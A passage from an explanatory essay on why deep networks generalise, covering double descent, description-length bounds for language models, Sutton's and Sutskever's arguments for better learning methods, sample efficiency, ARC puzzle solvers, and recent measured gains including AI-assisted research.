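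In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in modern image networks, most clearly when they deliberately mislabelled some of the images. They also found that more data can hurt, because fitting it takes a larger model, which moves the peak towards larger sizes. At some sizes, a translation model trained on 18,000 sentence pairs did worse than one trained on 4,000. Stopping training early often removes the peak, so developers who do this may never see it.

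### Counting bits instead of parameters

A better guarantee uses description length, as the minimum description length principle does. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives every possible predictor a description in bits, with no description being the beginning of another. For any one predictor, the chance that its error on *n* independent examples is lower than its true error by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Allow a total failure probability of δ, and give a predictor with an *L*-bit description a share of 2⁻ᴸ of it. These shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) equal to δ × 2⁻ᴸ gives, for all the predictors at once,

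true error ≤ training error + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

The Occam bound limits, with high probability, how far a network's test error can exceed its training error. This margin depends on the number of training examples and the number of bits needed to describe the network, not on the number of parameters. With 50,000 examples, a million-parameter network stored in 32 million bits has a margin far above 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. If someone can compress the same network to 10,000 bits, the margin falls to 26 percentage points.

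The formula also resolves the puzzle about random labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them all almost certainly has a description at least about that long. This gives a margin above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A network of the same size trained on true labels can have a short description and therefore a useful guarantee.

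For this guarantee, the code can't depend on the training examples. In Blier and Ollivier's calculation, Bob already had the training images, which helped him reconstruct the network from very few bits. That is fair for sending labels, but here a code that used the images could give a very short description to the rule "answer correctly on these images and wrongly on all others".

In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that this older kind of theory already explains overparameterisation, double descent and the ability to fit noise. A designer can let a model represent almost anything but give it a mild preference for simple solutions, instead of restricting it to a few functions. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows for higher powers. It can follow a complicated curve when the data require one, and even fit pure noise,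 but it stays close to a simple curve when that is enough. Neural networks are therefore not unique in this respect. Wilson thinks they are unusual in learning their own representations and in working on so many kinds of problem.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that a soft preference over a universal family prevents underfitting, but they object that it prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. They disagree with Wilson less than it seems, because Wilson's guarantee depends on the data having a solution with a short description, which no theorem can ensure.

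### Bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues applied the description-length bound to GPT-2 models with 124 million or more parameters. They had to train the models in a form that would compress well. Each network starts from random values, which a receiver can regenerate from a short seed, and training changes those values only in restricted ways.

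One restriction writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, this can reduce the count of numbers from 589,824 to 6,144. A further restriction generates all of these numbers from a still shorter list, using a fixed random matrix that the receiver can also rebuild. Only the short list, with each entry rounded to one of a few values, counts towards the length of the description.

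The best guarantees were a log loss of at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing evenly among all tokens, and an error rate of at most 96.4% in predicting the next token, compared with more than 99.99% for guessing. These guarantees are weak, but the model had provably learned something that holds for new documents. Larger models had better bounds, although counting parameters would suggest the opposite.

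The compressed models wrote poor text, and the bound treated each document as a single example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count every token as an example, even though tokens in a document depend on one another. With so many more examples, the bound stays useful for models with much longer descriptions. Meta's LLaMA 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, its description takes 140 billion bits, and the formula above gives a margin of about 16 percentage points on the error rate. Their bounds covered this model, which people were using in practice. Bounds of this type come close to the theory that Jackel had expected by 2000.

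Lotfi and colleagues also found that compressing a model damaged its recall of random sequences sooner than its recall of structured ones. We would expect this if patterns take fewer bits to store than isolated facts.

Most language models satisfy the textbook rule about parameters and examples, because they train on many more tokens than they have parameters. If a model sees each passage only once, its loss on a passage just before it updates on that passage measures how well it predicts unseen text. A model that generalises can still memorise particular passages, especially ones that appear many times. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

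### Why training might find short descriptions

The bounds apply to a compressible network that fits the data, but they don't explain why training should produce one. Earlier arguments suggested that simple functions take up more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, and Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for networks whose weights take a limited number of values. They showed that if a narrow network can produce the correct labels, an unexpectedly large share of the weight settings of a much wider network compute the same function.

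Suppose that share is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. After about 55,000 training examples, a setting drawn at random from those that fit the examples will probably have an error below 10%, even if the wide network has billions of parameters. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments in which random search, without gradient descent, found networks that generalise well.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a related bound for a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all parameter settings in a fixed range. Choose any setting *w*, and let 2⁻ᶜ be the share of settings whose log loss differs from that of *w* by no more than ε bits on every possible input and label. Over *N* labels,

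the learner's expected total loss ≤ the expected total loss of *w* + *C* + *N*ε.

If *C* is 10,000 and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 11,000 extra bits over a million labels. The bound still holds when later inputs come from a different source, such as when a classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals moves to indoor ones. This requires the matching settings to agree with *w* on every input that might occur, which can make *C* much larger. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate *C* for a real network.

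The bound also holds for a family of polynomials, so it can't explain what is special about neural networks. Bushnaq hoped to show that a network able to simulate a computer has nearly the same inductive bias as a mixture of programs with limited time and memory. The proof turned out harder than expected, even for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

Both results concern random or Bayesian choice among settings, whereas real training uses gradient descent. Jacot's 2025 result concerns residual networks, whose layers each add a correction to their input. Under certain assumptions, a particular measure of the size of the weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Training that kept this measure low would therefore favour small circuits, which would be another way for it to arrive at simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues caution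 that nobody has yet shown that practical training keeps the measure low.

### Limits of the bounds

Ebtekar and colleagues cite three uses for a theory of generalisation: guaranteeing low error on new data, limiting the gap between training and test error, and helping people choose a model. The bounds for language models mainly serve the second use. Researchers have to train the network, measure its error and compress it before they can calculate a bound, so they can't use the bound to tell in advance whether a new architecture will fit a new problem.

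The bounds are also loose. They allow a gap of 16 points, but a model that is trained on most of its text only once should have almost no gap. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bounds and showed why the gap should shrink as models and data grow together. Its results don't give the exponents in the scaling laws, which researchers still have to measure.

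Most of these guarantees apply only to data like the training data. The token-level bound is narrower still, since it covers only other ways the training documents might have continued, token by token, and not new documents. A low average error is also weak evidence of good performance on rare tasks or longer inputs. For example, Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed on sequences longer than those they were trained on, and a good bound at the training length would not have predicted this.

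## Whether a better learning algorithm is still missing

Some researchers who accept that large models work still think a better learning method is missing, because people handle unfamiliar situations more reliably than these models do. Two of them, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, helped create the current methods. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024.

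### Sutton's case for learning from experience

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models are a dead end. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and he thinks this gives it no goal in the outside world and no standard of truth. An animal that expects food somewhere and finds none can correct its expectation, but a chatbot that gives bad advice usually isn't told the result, and its parameters wouldn't change if it were.

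Sutton thinks that large models only partly follow *The Bitter Lesson*. They use enormous amounts of computation, but also enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text, which is in limited supply. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large models. In the episode description on Podfriend, Patel gives what he considers the strongest version of the argument, which is that language models can't learn on the job and more scale won't change that, so someone will have to invent an architecture that can. An agent with this architecture would learn as it went along, as animals do, so it wouldn't need a special training phase.

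Sutton presented a design for an agent of this kind in 2025. He calls it OaK, for "options and knowledge". It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and repeats these steps for as long as it runs:

1. It learns which actions lead to reward.
2. It builds new features, or descriptions of its situation, out of the ones it already has, and ranks them by usefulness.
3. For each highly ranked feature, it sets itself the task of bringing that feature about without giving up too much reward.
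4. It learns a way of behaving that completes each task, called an *option*, and learns to predict what each option leads to.
5. It plans by chaining these predictions together, and keeps the features that led to better plans.

A household robot might find that "the lamp is on" is a useful feature and practise switching lamps on. Once it could predict the result, it could treat "switch on the lamp" as a single step in a longer plan.

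OaK is meant to invent its own features, which Samuel's checkers program could not do. But in 2025 it was only a plan. Sutton acknowledged that it depends on generating good new features and training deep networks continually, and that nobody could yet do either reliably.

It is well documented that networks trained continually can gradually lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve. A method called *continual backpropagation* prevents this loss of learning ability by regularly replacing a few little-used units with random ones.

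Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They therefore call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also says the ideas behind continual backpropagation can cure *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. So Sutton accepts a very large number of tuned parameters but objects to tuning them once, on text, and then freezing them.

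### Adding rewards to a language model

Patel argued in the interview that a language model could be the foundation for learning from experience. Developers already do something like this when they pretrain a model on text and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward does supply a standard of truth.

Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how much reinforcement learning adds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something else. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his numbers for four OpenAI models, with a capability score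 that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in the loss. GPT-4.5, which had clearly better pretraining, gained only 10. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved at nearly the same loss, from 130 to 133 to 140.

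These numbers partly support Sutton, since learning from rewards improved these models more than better text prediction did. But they weaken his stronger claim that language models are a dead end, because the learning from rewards started with a pretrained model. An agent that began with random actions would almost never solve a hard mathematics problem, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

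His point about frozen parameters still applies. A deployed model can adapt to its input and keep notes in files, but its parameters don't change until the developer trains it again. Whether this matters depends on how much of what a job requires can be written down. Notes could easily cover what a new employee learns about who is responsible for what, but they may not capture the feel for a craft that comes with years of practice.

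### Sutskever's case for better generalisation

Sutskever complains that models need far too many examples for what they learn. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain why a model can do brilliantly on difficult tests but, when fixing bugs in ordinary work, bring back one it has just fixed.

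People may learn from little data because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, which are ancient. But people also learn reading, mathematics and programming from little data, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as evidence that people have a better general method of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. This evidence isn't conclusive, since evolution could have supplied more basic abilities, such as noticing objects and causes, that make all later learning easier.

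He also thinks the field has been pursuing the wrong goal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He pictures a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but learns any job quickly.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. Some readers took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them freely, so they can't be assessed.

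Jakub Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old job, is much more confident in the existing approach. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, he argues that most techniques in AI only bring out abilities that come from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He lists the abilities that appeared as the loss on OpenAI's test set fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, and GPT-4 could reason productively in steps at 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

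Solving open problems is hard to reconcile with the picture of a student who has only memorised techniques. But progress has been uneven in a way that fits Sutskever's account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. If reinforcement learning had made the models better learners in general, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too.

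### How much data a learner needs

Sutskever's claim is partly about sample efficiency, which researchers can measure. By age 13, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times the child's amount. The leading models of 2026 were presumably trained on at least as much text.

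According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data adds 0.02 per token to the loss of a model trained on 36 trillion tokens. It adds 2.2 for a model trained on the roughly 130 million tokens in a child's 100 million words, which is more than the 1.82 that comes from the unpredictability of text itself. This shows why chatbots are trained on far more words than a child gets, although the estimate applies the formula far below the range that DeepMind tested and assumes a single pass through the text.

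The comparison is unfair because a child learns from seeing, handling things and getting responses from people, as well as from 100 million words. It also leaves out that the model learns dozens of languages, several legal systems and most programming languages, which no 13-year-old knows.

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a harder version. In the first year, the winning entries used a modified transformer and scored higher on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by putting easy text before hard text, and most gained little or nothing. The winner in 2024 combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. The organisers found that entries that used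 more computation tended to do better, even though the amount of text was fixed. From 2025 they limited training to ten passes through the text.

Ordinary networks can learn much of grammar from the amount of language a child encounters, which is far less than large models are trained on. The tests did not measure the world knowledge or reasoning that people use chatbots for.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford (2025) studied how far computation can substitute for data by fixing the training text at 200 million tokens and placing no limit on computation. Enlarging the model or making more passes over the text eventually caused overfitting, but a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks improved results further. In the limit of infinite computation, the two methods together did as well as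 standard training would with 5.17 times as much text. A single smaller network trained to imitate the group of networks kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

This result uses only old techniques, and averaging many predictors is the central idea of Solomonoff's theory. So developers who run short of text can make some easy gains without a new principle. But making up a factor of 270,000 would take about eight successive gains of this size.

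### Puzzles solved without pretraining

The ARC tests, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, measure learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solomonoff gave his 1956 machine very similar exercises.

CompressARC, built by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu in 2025, solves some of these puzzles solely by looking for a short description of each one. Suppose a puzzle has three worked examples, each with an answer grid of nine cells in ten possible colours. Listing the colours of all 27 cells takes about 90 bits. If "mirror the input" takes 15 bits and reproduces all three answers, it is a much shorter description, and it also gives the missing fourth answer.

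CompressARC trains a new network for each puzzle instead of searching through written instructions like this one. The network has 76,000 parameters, which start at random values, and it turns a code into all the grids in the puzzle, including the missing one. Gradient descent lowers the sum of the information in the code and the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. Errors on the missing grid aren't counted, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from a short description of the rest. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

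CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the test, without training on any other puzzle. That is impressive for a direct application of minimum description length. However, Liao and Gu also built a lot of knowledge into the network's design, such as that colours are interchangeable and that directions matter. CompressARC can fill in regions and crop shapes, but it can't count or repeat an operation many times.

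*Tiny recursive models* are another small alternative. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's version, from October 2025, has two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and repeatedly applies the same network to update the notes several times and then the draft. It simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from a few months earlier. Both models were trained only on ARC-type puzzles, with many extra copies made by rotating grids and swapping colours.

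| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| Tiny recursive model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | undisclosed | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | undisclosed | 96% | 84.6% |

The small systems were scored on public puzzles and the large models on puzzles the organisers keep private, so small differences between their scores mean little. When the tiny recursive model appeared, it beat several leading language models on the first test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37%, but within months large models were scoring far higher than it had.

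The small systems show that a learner can get far on abstract puzzles without training on internet text. But they were built for coloured grids, while the large models also write software and discuss law. A third version of ARC, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. People could finish the games, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Those models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the launch scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

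### Where the recent gains came from

The cleanest measurement of how much algorithms have mattered so far comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The hardware is also fixed, so faster computers don't account for any of the improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 82 steps, a 33-fold speedup that averages a little over 4% per step.

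The effects of methods and computation are much harder to separate at the scale of leading models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that splits a network into specialised parts might save only 10% of the computation at a small scale but be four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. The gain then depends on both the method and the scale, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

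OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A drop from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

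Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer scheme has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If each token covered 5% more text, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 on the old scale. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than it looks, and the acceleration smaller. The change can't have produced the steep fall in 2026, though, because it came earlier. Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same data with the same tokens and got 0.819, so at least one other developer has reached similar levels.

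Even a perfectly accurate curve would not show why the loss fell. By the rule in the 2020 scaling laws, about 30 times the computation would lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.76 without any new methods. This estimate is crude because the rule came from web text and ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove. But successive GPT models used to grow by a factor of about 100, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer. A 30-fold increase would therefore not be unusual.

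There is also good reason to expect that growth to have come all at once. GPT-5 used less computation for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes this to a shortage of chips and to the discovery that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve a model. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the simplest explanation for the 2026 figures is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at the same time. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation, but it doesn't divide the credit between research and computation.

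To separate the effect of the new recipe from the effect of scale, someone would have to train the old recipe at the new scale and the new recipe at the old scale, and publish all the losses. OpenAI has released one number per model. These data show that the age of scaling didn't end in 2025 with pretraining exhausted, but they can't show whether OpenAI found a better learning method or mainly scaled up the one it had.

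Anthropic's record suggests that methods matter a lot. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took much less, IT之家 reports. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ to stay on the old growth trend. METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and ruled out extra computation as the cause.

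None of these gains looks like the discovery that Sutskever or Sutton has in mind. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, the models are still transformers, pretrained to minimize log loss and then trained on rewards. Many improvements to one recipe can add up to a large gain, as the 82 steps in the training contest did, without changing the kind of learner it produces.

### Searching for the algorithm by machine

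People may not have to find the missing method themselves. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a machine had discovered a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed the ones people had designed.

A learning rule determines how an agent changes its predictions and behaviour after an experience. Designers normally derive the rule from a principle, as Sutton did with *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each prediction towards a later, better-informed one, much as Samuel's checkers program did. Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the rule. The network receives the agent's outputs and rewards over a period of time and produces targets for the agent to move towards. They assigned no meaning in advance to some of the agent's outputs, so the search for a rule could determine what was worth predicting.

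Many agents then learned to play Atari games under this rule, and the team used gradient descent to adjust the rule's parameters so that the agents would earn more reward later. The rule found using 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games, including the one in DeepMind's MuZero. It also did better than MuZero on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. The search took the equivalent of about three full experiments on the Atari games.

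The discovered rule is a general learning procedure in a useful sense, and it came from tuning many parameters on a lot of experience rather than from a theory of induction. Rules discovered using more games, and more varied ones, worked better on new games, while a rule discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. The search improved only the learning rule, and the agents were still deep networks trained by gradient descent.

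Language models can look for better methods more directly, by writing and testing code. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training contest's record run, which was already highly optimised. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while human contributors need roughly $2,500 for each percentage point. Newer models have since overtaken both.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI in research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence from the public report. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration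 could be the same gain arriving a year later.

Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. He has watched a model settle one open mathematical question after another, and he thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but he points out that its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.
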